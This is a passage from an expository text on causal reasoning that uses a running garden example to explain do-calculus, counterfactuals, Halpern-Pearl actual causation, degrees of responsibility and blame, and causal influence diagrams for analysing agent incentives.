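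- **Rule 3 lets one add or drop an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once two groups of arrows are gone, those into X and those into any member of Z that is not upstream of W. Setting the sprinkler leaves the probability of rain at 0.5.

Rule 3 makes an exception for members of Z upstream of W because acting on them can change what W is evidence for. Suppose W is a neighbour's report that she heard the sprinkler. On an ordinary day, her report is evidence of a clear sky and makes rain less likely. If the gardener has set the sprinkler by choice, her report is not evidence about the sky, so one can't drop the action from the expression.

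Pearl demonstrates the rules on a model in which a hidden genotype affects both smoking (X) and lung cancer (Y). Smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar (Z) in the lungs, and the genotype does not affect tar directly. We cannot adjust for the genotype because it is unmeasured, but we can still compute the effect of smoking on cancer.

1. Split the effect by the amount of tar: P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x)), summed over z.
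2. By rule 2, P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x). The only back-door path from smoking to tar passes through cancer, which is a collider and blocks it.
3. By rule 2 again, P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)). By rule 3, this equals P(y | do(z)), because smoking affects cancer only through tar.
4. Smoking blocks the back-door path from tar to cancer, so P(y | do(z)) = Σ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′), summed over all levels of smoking x′.

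Putting the pieces together gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) · Σ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′),

where the outer sum is over z and the inner one over x′. Everything on the right can come from observation. The answer is only as good as the diagram, though, and an effect of smoking on cancer that bypasses tar would spoil it.

In 1994 Pearl described the rules as "possibly complete". By 2012 he could cite two proofs from 2006 that they are complete for causal effects. This means that if repeated use of the rules cannot remove every do from an expression, the effect is not identifiable from the diagram and the observed data. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) restates the rules using switches like F. One may then drop an action if the outcome is independent of that action's switch given everything else in the expression, and the rules follow directly from the definition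 of conditional independence.

### Influence as a set of distributions

With the do-operator we can make the definition of influence exact. Let A be the set of choices available to an agent. The agent's influence on X is the set of distributions of X that those choices produce:

{P(X | do(a)) : a in A}.

The agent influences X if its available actions can give X more than one probability distribution. If the gardener can only switch the sprinkler on or off, the probability of wet grass can be 0.95 or 0.50, but the probability of rain is 0.5 either way, so the gardener influences whether the grass is wet but not whether it rains. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, also bases his account of causation on a set of probability distributions, one for each action, over what would follow. He argues that a decision-maker needs only these distributions and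 a measure of how bad each outcome would be.

For a variable that is not downstream of the agent's choice, the set has only one member, as the earlier d-separation argument implied. The truncated factorisation gives the same result, because when we sum the product for do(S = s) over the values of the downstream variables, starting with those furthest down, each of their tables sums to 1 and disappears. In the garden, this leaves P(C) · P(R | C), which doesn't contain S.

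A directed path is therefore necessary for influence but not sufficient, because effects can cancel. With the neighbour and her equally reliable hose, the grass is wet with probability 0.95 whatever the gardener does. If he could also lock up her hose, the probability would be 0.95 with the sprinkler on and 0.50 with it off, so he would regain his influence. Influence depends on which combinations of actions are available, and one can't always infer it from the effects of each action alone.

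An agent can also have good reason to choose carefully when it can't influence the event that concerns it. In Dawid's example, taking an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain but does change how bad rain would be for the person. He doubts that such a decision is a causal problem. But it is one in a diagram that includes whether the person gets wet, because taking the umbrella influences that.

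### Policies and the value of looking first

Agents seldom fix a variable at one value regardless of circumstances. They usually follow a policy, and a policy is a soft intervention. It keeps a table for the chosen variable in the product but replaces the old table with a new one. If P*(x | z) is the probability that the agent chooses x after seeing z, Pearl's formula is

P(y | policy) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(x | z) · P(z), summed over x and z.

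The last factor is the ordinary distribution of Z, because the agent cannot base its choice on anything that the choice affects. If the gardener waters on clear days and never on cloudy ones, the grass is wet with probability 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.86.

The agent's observations limit which policies it can follow. Suppose a water shortage allows the gardener to run the sprinkler on only half of all days.

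| What he sees before deciding | Best policy | Probability of wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Toss a coin | 0.725 |
| The sky | Water when it is clear | 0.86 |
| Whether it rains | Water when it is dry | 0.95 |

He uses the same amount of water each time. Without the shortage, looking at the sky wouldn't widen the range of probabilities of wet grass he could bring about, because always watering would give the maximum of 0.95 and never watering would give the minimum of 0.50.

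*Probabilistic Structural Controllability in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos, 2015) arranges policies in a hierarchy by the information they use. A class-0 policy uses none but may randomise. A class-1 policy can respond to the parents of the variable that the agent sets, class 2 adds the parents of those parents, and so on up to class ∞, which can respond to everything upstream. The gardener's policy of watering on clear days belongs to class 1. His policy of watering when it is dry falls outside the hierarchy because rain isn't upstream of the sprinkler. Pearl's formula still allows this policy because rain isn't downstream of the sprinkler.

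If nothing else in the diagram responds to what the agent knows, moving up the hierarchy never lowers the best result the agent can achieve, because it can ignore the extra information. From class 1 upwards, the agent can also do at least as well as it would by not intervening, because it can copy the mechanism it has replaced. A class-0 policy can do worse than not intervening. In an example from Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos, Y is always the opposite of X, and the target is for the two to differ. The system always meets this target without intervention, so fixing Y at either value can only reduce how often it does.

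Suppose a staircase light is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions, and someone sets the upstairs switch by tossing a fair coin. A person who controls the downstairs switch but can't see the upstairs one has no influence on the light, which is on with probability 0.5 whatever they do. If they can see the upstairs switch, they can choose whether the light is on. The wiring is the same in both cases, so a claim that an agent has no influence on something needs to specify what the agent can observe as well as what it can set.

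Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos also show where an agent should act. The agent follows the arrows backwards from the target and stops on each route at the first variable it can set. If it can set all of these variables and see everything upstream of them, it gains nothing from also acting further back. This guarantee requires information that real agents seldom have in full.

### Is a deliberate act an intervention?

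The do-operator deletes the arrows into the agent's action, but real decisions have causes. The gardener waters because of what he sees and wants, and perhaps because of things he hasn't noticed.

Meek and Glymour's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) addresses this in discussing the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by how good the world probably is given that the agent performs it, while causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. Meek and Glymour argue that both could use the same formula for expected utility and disagree only about whether to condition on the act itself or on a separate event that brings it about. In a passage quoted in Reuben Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, they write that the causal theorist holds that "an intervention occurs" when someone decides, and the evidential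 theorist denies this.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern reconstructs the argument behind this. The agent's option is represented by a variable I that has no causes in the diagram and fixes the value of the act. The Markov condition then makes I independent of everything except the act and its effects. In the garden example, I has one arrow, which points to the sprinkler. Finding the sprinkler on lowers the probability of rain to 0.3, but conditioning on I = on leaves it at 0.5. Hoping for rain therefore gives the gardener no reason to leave the sprinkler off.

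Treating a choice as an intervention is awkward when the agent has reason to think that the choice has causes in the diagram, as in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted it. Stern describes how an interventionist could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors under consideration, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices.

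Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), objects that a suitable event I may not exist. If earlier causes fully determine what a robot does, its actions have no independent cause, but the robot still has decisions to make. Even where there is an independent cause, the agent may have no control over it. For example, random electrical fluctuations in someone's muscles would count as interventions in the technical sense.

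He also emphasizes Stern's point about agents who are unsure which causal model is true. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two models. In the first, an intervention and an outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and in the second each has a chance of 0.1. The two events are independent within each model, but conditioning on the intervention raises the agent's credence in the first model from 0.5 to 0.9, and so raises the probability of the outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that used this probability to decide would be acting on a correlation it knows is not causal.

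The example refutes the simple method of conditioning on I, but not the use of the do-operator. One can compute P(y | do(x)) within each model and then average the results, weighting each model by the agent's credence in it before it acted. This gives 0.5 for either choice. Stern has proposed a decision rule of this form. Schwarz thinks that once we average over causal models in this way, we can describe Newcomb's problem so that interventions are no longer needed.

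A further gap arises when the agent already has evidence about something downstream of the action. Suppose a reliable forecaster tells the gardener that the grass will be wet this evening. Rain is then certain if he leaves the sprinkler off, but only about 0.53 probable if he turns it on. If he hopes for rain, conditioning on I would favour leaving the sprinkler off, even though the sprinkler has no effect on rain. Stern proposes to close both gaps by requiring that, just before a genuine choice, the objective chances do not favour any option. In Schwarz's example, the intervention would then have the same chance under both models, so it could not be evidence for either. This is a strong condition for agents with habits, and Stern does not claim to have established it.

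### Starting from the decision instead

*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) defines causes in terms of decisions. It starts with a set of acts and a set of possible states of the world, where each state determines what would happen under each act. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, there are four relevant states: the smoker gets cancer only by continuing, only by quitting, either way, or neither way. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the decision-maker considers possible, it takes the same value whichever act they choose. Otherwise, the decision is a cause of the variable.

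This test is stricter than comparing distributions. In the garden with the compensating neighbour, the sprinkler's valve might work on a day when the neighbour's hose would have failed. The gardener's choice would make a difference that day, so the grass is responsive to his decision even though its distribution is the same whatever he decides.

Causal claims about other variables then depend on which decisions are available. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, a person's sex at birth may count as a cause of breast cancer relative to a decision about genetic surgery at conception, but not relative to a decision about a sex-change operation at birth.

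Dawid takes free choice as a primitive notion. In his framework an action has no probability distribution, so it makes no sense to ask whether the agent's action is correlated with the sky. The question is instead whether records of other cases are relevant to the agent's decision. The simplest assumption that would make them relevant is that, given the treatment, the outcome has the same distribution whether someone imposed the treatment or it came about in the ordinary way. For the gardener, this assumption fails across all days, where the figures are 0.95 and 0.93, but holds among clear days, where both are 0.92. An experiment could test the assumption, so asking whether it holds is more useful than asking whether the gardener's will is free. But Dawid's approach assumes free choice, so it cannot show that an agent whose choice others can predict is choosing freely.

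The economist Pablo Schenone has derived the diagram itself from preferences. He proves that a decision-maker's preferences satisfy certain axioms if and only if a unique directed acyclic graph represents them, with arrows from cause to effect. The graph captures what the decision-maker believes the causes to be, so a gardener with consistent preferences would have one even if her beliefs about rain were false.

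### Side effects and hidden causes of the act

Acts often have side effects that keep them from being clean interventions. Heckerman and Shachter imagine making a person wealthy by giving them a large sum that they know is stolen. This would affect most people's happiness directly as well as through their wealth, so it isn't an intervention on wealth alone. They point out that recognising this requires already knowing some of the causal structure. In the garden, suppose a cover keeps rain off the lawn and the gardener has to remove it to run the sprinkler. The grass is now certain to be dry if he leaves the sprinkler off, and still has a 0.95 probability of being wet if he turns it on. His act therefore raises the probability of wet grass by 0.95, more than twice the effect of the sprinkler alone. The diagram can represent this if the act is its own variable, with an arrow to every variable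 it directly affects.

The other common failure occurs when the act depends on an unrecorded cause of the outcome. Suppose the gardener believes that he waters on a whim, but his knee aches when the sky is cloudy, and the ache tends to keep him indoors. If his choices follow the sky as closely as his old habit did, he will expect wet grass on half of the days when he leaves the sprinkler off but find it on about 59% of them. If his choices depend on the sky only through the ache, he can fix this by recording the ache and comparing days on which his knee felt the same. If he doesn't know what influences his choices, he can decide by the morning coin toss instead.

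## Working out what would have happened otherwise

The do-operator is used to predict what an action would do on days in general. Now suppose the sprinkler was on this morning, the grass is wet, and the gardener wonders whether it would be wet if he had left the sprinkler off. Taking account of what happened today requires a structural causal model, in which each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and a random background variable. All the randomness is in the background variables, so their values determine all the others.

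The garden needs four equations:

- The sky is cloudy or clear, with probability 0.5 each.
- For rain, draw a random number between 0 and 1. It rains if the number is below 0.8 under a cloudy sky, or below 0.2 under a clear one.
- For the sprinkler, draw a second number. The gardener waters if it is below 0.1 under a cloudy sky, or below 0.5 under a clear one.
- The grass is wet if it rains, or if the sprinkler is on and the valve works. The valve works with probability 0.9.

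These equations reproduce the earlier probability tables. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant, so the earlier results for do(S = 1) and do(S = 0) still hold. A counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Update the probabilities of the background variables on what was observed.
2. Change the variable in question by replacing its equation with a constant.
3. Recompute the other variables, using the updated background.

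The table works through this for a day when the sprinkler was on.

| Rain | Valve | Probability, given sprinkler on | Probability, given wet grass too | Grass if the sprinkler had been off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | works | 0.27 | 0.29 | wet |
| yes | stuck | 0.03 | 0.03 | wet |
| no | works | 0.63 | 0.68 | dry |
| no | stuck | 0.07 | 0 | dry |

The probability that the grass would have been wet anyway is 0.3/0.93, or about 0.32. The probability that the sprinkler was necessary for the wet grass, called the probability of necessity, is therefore about 0.68. Conversely, if the sprinkler was off and the grass stayed dry, there was no rain, so turning the sprinkler on would have wet the grass with probability 0.9.

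The figure of 0.32 is lower than both earlier figures for a sprinkler that is off, which were 0.586 from the record and 0.50 from intervention. It is lower because the gardener chose to water today, which suggests a clear sky, and rain is less likely when the sky is clear.

Let G<sub>S=0</sub> denote the state the grass would have had with the sprinkler off. The quantity we want is then P(G<sub>S=0</sub> = wet | S = on, G = wet), which involves both the actual state of the grass and the state it would have had. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an expression like this refers to two different worlds, so one cannot write it using observed and interventional probabilities alone. In a structural model, the two worlds share their background variables. The probability of a claim about both worlds is the sum of the probabilities of all the background settings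 for which each part of the claim is true in its own world.

### Models that agree on every experiment

Suppose half of all patients recover from an illness, whether or not they take a drug. Here are two structural models of this, each with a background variable U that is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

- In the first model, the patient recovers if U = 1. The drug does nothing.
- In the second model, the patient recovers if U = 1 and they took the drug, or if U = 0 and they did not. The drug cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering.

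A randomised trial would give the same result under either model, with half of each group recovering. But if Alice took the drug and recovered, the first model implies that she would certainly have recovered without it, and the second implies that she certainly would not have. *What is a good matching of probability measures* (2025) uses a patient like Alice to argue that counterfactual claims about individuals generally rest on a choice of assumptions, because even randomised experiments can't refute them.

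A doctor who prescribes this drug has no influence on recovery in either model. In the second model, however, the prescription changes whether each patient recovers, so recovery is responsive to the doctor's decision in Heckerman and Shachter's sense.

The exact balance in this example is not essential. Consider the probability that a clear, dry day in the garden would have been rainy if the sky had been cloudy. The equations above use one random number for both kinds of sky, which makes this probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If each kind of sky had its own independent random number, it would be 0.8. It would be 1 if the days that would be dry under a cloudy sky were exactly the days that would be rainy under a clear one. All three versions give the same probabilities of rain, 0.8 under a cloudy sky and 0.2 under a clear one.

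If we also assume that cloud never prevents rain that would have fallen from a clear sky, the answer is 0.75. Without such an assumption, we can say only that it lies between 0.75 and 1. The assumption is an example of monotonicity, which Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, mention as one way to identify a counterfactual that experiments cannot. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes a way to separate counterfactual assumptions from interventional ones, so that an analyst can vary the untestable counterfactual assumptions without changing the interventional ones.

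The gardener's 0.32 doesn't have this problem, because with the sprinkler off, the grass is wet exactly when it rains, and the sprinkler does not affect the rain. Any structural model with the same diagram and tables therefore gives the same answer. The gardener can check it against his records by counting how often it rained on days when the sprinkler was on and the grass was wet.

### What counterfactual randomisation can test

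An ordinary randomised trial overrides what people would have chosen without recording it, whereas counterfactual randomisation records that choice first. The gardener could write down each morning whether he intends to water, then toss a coin to decide whether the sprinkler runs. Among the days when he intended to water but the sprinkler stayed off because of the coin toss, the grass would be wet 30% of the time. This is P(G<sub>S=0</sub> = wet | S = on), which is a counterfactual probability because it concerns days on which he would otherwise have turned the sprinkler on.

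In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim work out what follows if experimenters can do this for every variable. In the weaker of two versions of the method, everything that responds directly to a variable receives the same randomised value, while the stronger version allows each response to receive a different value. A patient's weight might then respond to one diet and their cholesterol to another. Each version lets experimenters test some counterfactual distributions, and Yang and Bareinboim give rules for reasoning about these distributions that use only assumptions an experiment could in principle refute.

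Neither version can show one individual's outcome under two settings. Shpitser and Pearl's example is the share of deaths among treated patients that would not have occurred without the treatment. Measuring this share directly would require both treating and not treating the same person. The gardener's experiment likewise yields 0.30 but not 0.32, because 0.32 also depends on the grass having been wet with the sprinkler on. He gets from 0.30 to 0.32 only by assuming that the sprinkler doesn't affect the rain.

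To use the method, the experimenter must also be able to learn the natural choice before overriding it, or to change what one of the affected variables responds to without changing the others. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the term "realizability" for the general question of whether physical operations can produce samples from the desired distribution.

### Passing a change along one path

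The compensating neighbour keeps the probability of wet grass at 0.95 by watering whenever she sees the sprinkler off. We can still work out the sprinkler's direct effect by supposing that it is off but the neighbour behaves as she would have if it were on. She stays indoors, only rain wets the grass, and the probability falls to 0.50.

This is a nested counterfactual, in which one variable takes the value it would have had in another hypothetical situation. With N for whether the neighbour waters, the grass in this situation is G<sub>S=0, N(S=1)</sub>. Yang and Bareinboim give a rule for removing the nesting:

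P(G<sub>S=0, N(S=1)</sub> = wet) = Σ P(G<sub>S=0, N=n</sub> = wet and N<sub>S=1</sub> = n), summed over the values n.

The natural direct effect of turning the sprinkler off is the result minus the probability of wet grass with the sprinkler on, or 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45. The neighbour's response cancels this effect exactly. If she tells whether the sprinkler is on by its sound, the gardener could test the figure by leaving it off and playing a recording of it. The neighbour would then respond to one value of S and the grass to the other, as in the stronger kind of counterfactual randomisation.

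Path-specific changes matter for agents because an agent may benefit from one consequence of an act and be indifferent to another. Instrumental control incentives and some accounts of intention are defined in terms of these changes, using diagrams that include the agent's goal.

### Having influence and having brought something about

Suppose it rained today, and the sprinkler was on with its valve working. Did the gardener make the grass wet? The usual test in law, the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have occurred without the act. Either the rain or the sprinkler alone would have made the grass wet, so by this test neither caused it.

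The gardener had influence over the grass this morning, but whether he caused it to be wet is a question of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, given everything that happened. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, note that structural equations describe the results of all possible interventions regardless of what actually happened, so a definition of actual causation can use them without being circular.

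Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Judea Pearl proposed the most influential definition of this kind. It applies to a structural model in which the values of all the background variables are known. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. In some contingency, where certain other variables are set to chosen values, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
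3. No smaller part of X = x would do. Without this condition, turning on the sprinkler and sneezing would count as a cause of the wet grass.

The versions of the definition differ in which contingencies the second condition allows.

| Version | Values in the contingency | Further requirement | Rain and sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | With X = x, the outcome still occurs in the contingency, even if any of the variables outside it return to their actual values | Each is a cause |
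| Updated (2005) | Any | The same, and also when only part of the contingency is in place | Each is a cause |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | None | Only the two together are a cause |

In the original and updated versions, one can test the sprinkler by imagining a day without rain. The grass is then wet with the sprinkler on and dry with it off, so the sprinkler is a cause. A similar argument works for the rain. The modified version doesn't allow this test, because it did rain. One has to change both the rain and the sprinkler to get dry grass, so each is only part of a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, treats a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough. He finds it natural to call the lightning and the match causes, which favours the earlier versions, but notes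 that only the modified version distinguishes this fire from one that needed both.

The restrictions on contingencies are for harder cases. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. We want Suzy's throw to be a cause and Billy's not to be, although the but-for test again fails for both. To get this result, we add variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No fact we could keep fixed would make the breaking depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

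A case described by Mark Hopkins and Pearl led to the updated definition. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot. C loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of death, because we may suppose that B shot and C did not. The updated definition rules this out by also considering what happens when only C's action changes. B then does not shoot, and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun.

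Under all three versions, anything that passes the but-for test is a cause. Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that one can only show that a definition is useful.

### Degrees of responsibility, and blame

If eleven people vote for the same candidate, each of them is a cause of the victory under the original definition. The same is true of the six who vote for the winner in a 6–5 election, but each of those six seems to matter more. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, capture the difference with a degree of responsibility:

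degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that one has to change before the outcome depends on the event in question. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before a given voter's switch could change the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. At 6–5, no one else has to switch first, so each voter in the majority has degree 1, and those who voted for the loser have degree 0. When rain and the sprinkler each suffice to wet the grass, each has degree 1/2, because one must be removed before removing the other would keep the grass dry.

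These degrees need not sum to 1. They sum to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities. They also describe votes already cast, whereas a voter's power before the vote depends on how the others might vote. Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) says that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. The measure is also useful in engineering, where a component with degree 1 for a system's correct behaviour is a single point of failure.

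Degree of responsibility is calculated as if all the facts were known, but an agent has to act without knowing them. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, using the probabilities the agent assigned to the possible situations before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to have the live bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10.

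If the gardener turns on the sprinkler under a clear sky, his degree of blame for wet grass is his expected degree of responsibility. With probability 0.72 it will stay dry and the valve will work, which makes his responsibility 1. With probability 0.18 it will rain and the valve will work, which makes it 1/2. Otherwise the valve is stuck and his responsibility is 0. His degree of blame is therefore 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81. This is higher than the sprinkler's effect on the probability of wet grass on clear days, 0.72, because he is partly responsible on days when rain would have wet the grass anyway.

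Blame depends on whose probabilities one uses. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what a competent doctor would have known. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that neither measure amounts to moral responsibility, and they deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had.

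### How much depends on the modeller

The main objection to these definitions is that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. In one example, an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Did flipping the switch cause it to arrive?

- If one variable records which track the train took, the answer is no in all three versions.
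- If two variables record whether each track is blocked, the answer is yes in the original and updated versions, which can imagine the left track blocked, and no in the modified one.
- If two variables record whether the train went down each track, the answer is yes in all three. One can hold fixed the fact that the train did not take the left track, and then it would not have arrived if the engineer had left the switch alone.

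The causes in the rain and sprinkler example also depend on which variables the model includes. If we add separate variables for whether the grass got wet from rain alone, from the sprinkler alone, or from both, rain and the sprinkler each become a full cause, even in the modified version. If we add only the variable for "sprinkler alone", rain becomes the sole cause in all three versions.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, replies that the disputed examples usually leave out something that matters. In one example, three switches control a lamp, and each switch has three positions. Switch A is in one position, and B and C are both in another. If the lamp goes on because two switches match, A seems irrelevant. If it goes on because some position has no switch in it, A seems to contribute. The two rules always give the same result, so a model with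 only the switches and the lamp can't distinguish them, but one with variables for the mechanism can. On this view, people who disagree about the cause often have different stories in mind, and a better model can show the difference. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once someone has made it, the world determines which equations are correct. For example, a lawyer who claims that one bullet, not another, killed the victim can support the claim with evidence about where the bullet entered.

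This is a good reply to many of the examples, but it doesn't show that adding variables eventually gives a stable answer. Halpern proves that even if every addition preserves all the relations among the existing variables, the verdict can alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often. He then shows that the alternation stops if one takes into account what is normal. Under suitable assumptions about normality, adding a variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but no further addition can turn it back.

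Normality addresses a separate problem. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in an unpoisoned cup of coffee, and the person who drinks it survives. Under the original and updated definitions, the antidote is a cause of survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, called such results a serious defect and fixed it by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. A contingency then counts only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. The modified definition handles the unpoisoned coffee better, since it makes the antidote at most part of a cause, but it still needs normality for a variant in which an assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote.

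The ranking depends on what "normal" means. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that it can mean statistically common, typical, expected by convention or required by morality, and that adding normality to a model makes the model harder to justify. In the garden, the updated definition tests whether the rain and the sprinkler are causes by considering a day with neither. Both are causes if that day is at least as normal as the actual one, but neither is if it is less normal or the two days cannot be ranked, even though the equations and the facts are the same.

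## Adding the agent's decision, information and goal

So far the gardener's diagram covers what he can do and what follows from it, but leaves out what he wants. An influence diagram adds this. It is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node:

- Chance nodes are ordinary random variables, such as rain.
- Decision nodes are variables whose values the agent chooses. The parents of a decision are the things the agent observes before choosing, and the arrows from them are information links.
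- Utility nodes are numbers that measure how well things turn out for the agent, which tries to maximise their expected sum.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them for prediction instead. It assumes that a system will do whatever best serves its utility, then uses the diagram to work out what the system would want to know, respond to or change.

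In a causal influence diagram, every arrow stands for direct causation. Some earlier writers, including Heckerman and Shachter, required arrows to be causal only downstream of the decision. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives an example where that is not enough. A decision D is 0 or 1, W copies it, and the utility is W + D. If we drop the arrow from W to the utility and write the utility as 2D, each policy gives the same probabilities as before. But the agent gains utility through W, and only the diagram with the arrow shows this.

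The structural version, a structural causal influence model, has an equation for every node except the decision. The missing equation is the agent's policy, which can depend on the agent's observations and on a private source of randomness. Once we fill in a policy, we have an ordinary structural causal model and can compute the effects of interventions and counterfactuals as before.

### The gardener's best policy

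In the gardener's influence diagram, the sprinkler S is the decision. We delete the table that described his habit, and the arrow from the sky to the sprinkler becomes an information link, because he sees the clouds before he chooses. We add a utility node with arrows from the grass and the sprinkler. Wet grass adds 1 to his utility, and watering subtracts 0.3.

| Policy | Probability of wet grass | Share of days he waters | Expected utility |
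|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always water | 0.95 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Water only when clear | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Water only when cloudy | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The best policy is to water only on clear days. Watering raises the probability of wet grass by 0.72 on a clear day, which is worth more than the 0.3 penalty for watering, but by only 0.18 on a cloudy day.

### Four questions about incentives

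Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable X can have for an agent with a single decision. Each has a test that uses only the graph.

| Property | Question | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it observed X before deciding? | X is not downstream of the decision, and the decision and the other observations do not d-separate X from every utility node downstream of the decision |
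| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could choose the rule that generates X? | A directed path leads from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | A directed path leads from X to the decision in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent change its utility by way of its decision's effect on X? | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node |

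The minimal reduction is the graph that remains after we delete every information link the agent can ignore without doing worse. We can find these links by applying the test for value of information to each observation in turn. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system can't measure physical activity, so it relies on a step count. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone would add no information. If the system received this estimate, the minimal reduction would omit the link from the estimate to the system's decision. The system would then have no incentive to control the estimate, because the only path from the estimate to the person's fitness runs through that link.

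The answers for the gardener are as follows.

| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.06 | 0.09 | yes | no |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.29 | no | no |
| Grass | not defined | 0.29 | no | yes |

**Value of information.** If the gardener couldn't see the sky, he would always water and earn 0.65. Seeing the sky raises this to 0.71, so the information is worth 0.06. If he could see whether it was raining, he would water only on dry days and earn 0.80, 0.09 more than he earns now. The wetness of the grass this evening has no value of information in this sense, because he can't observe it before making a decision that affects it.

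**Value of control.** If the gardener could choose whether it rained, he would make it rain every day, never water, and earn 1. Control of the rain would be worth 0.29. Control of the sky would be worth only 0.09, because it rains only 80% of the time under cloud. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that value of control overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Value of information has a similar fault, because a pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the altitude sensors were beyond repair.

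The sky has a **response incentive** because every optimal policy for the gardener depends on it. Rain has none, because he decides without seeing it. If he sees both the sky and the rain, seeing the sky gives him no further useful information, so the minimal reduction omits the information link from the sky to his decision. The sky still has a response incentive, because it affects the rain and he responds to the rain.

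Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. We want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but we do not want a university's grade predictor to respond to an applicant's race. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's later grades. The predictor sees the student's school and gender, and gender has no effect on grades. Race has a response incentive, but gender does not, because an optimal predictor can ignore gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would sometimes change the decision. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the incentive, but race then has value of information, so the predictor would use race if some other input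 revealed it.

**Instrumental control incentive.** This combines the usefulness of controlling X with the agent's ability to do so. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, in which X takes the value it would have had under a different decision d while everything else follows the actual decision. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some observation and some alternative d for which

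E[utility with X as it would be under d | observation] ≠ E[utility | observation].

On a clear day, the gardener waters the grass and has an expected utility of 0.62. Suppose he still pays for the water, but the grass is only as wet as it would have been with the sprinkler off. His expected utility is then 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Because the two values differ, he has an instrumental control incentive on the grass. He has none on the rain, because his decision doesn't affect it, so replacing the rain with its value under another decision would leave his expected utility unchanged.

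### Possible, present and large

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if no model with a given graph has an incentive that the test rules out for that graph. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. If a test does not rule out an incentive, this therefore shows only that the incentive is possible.

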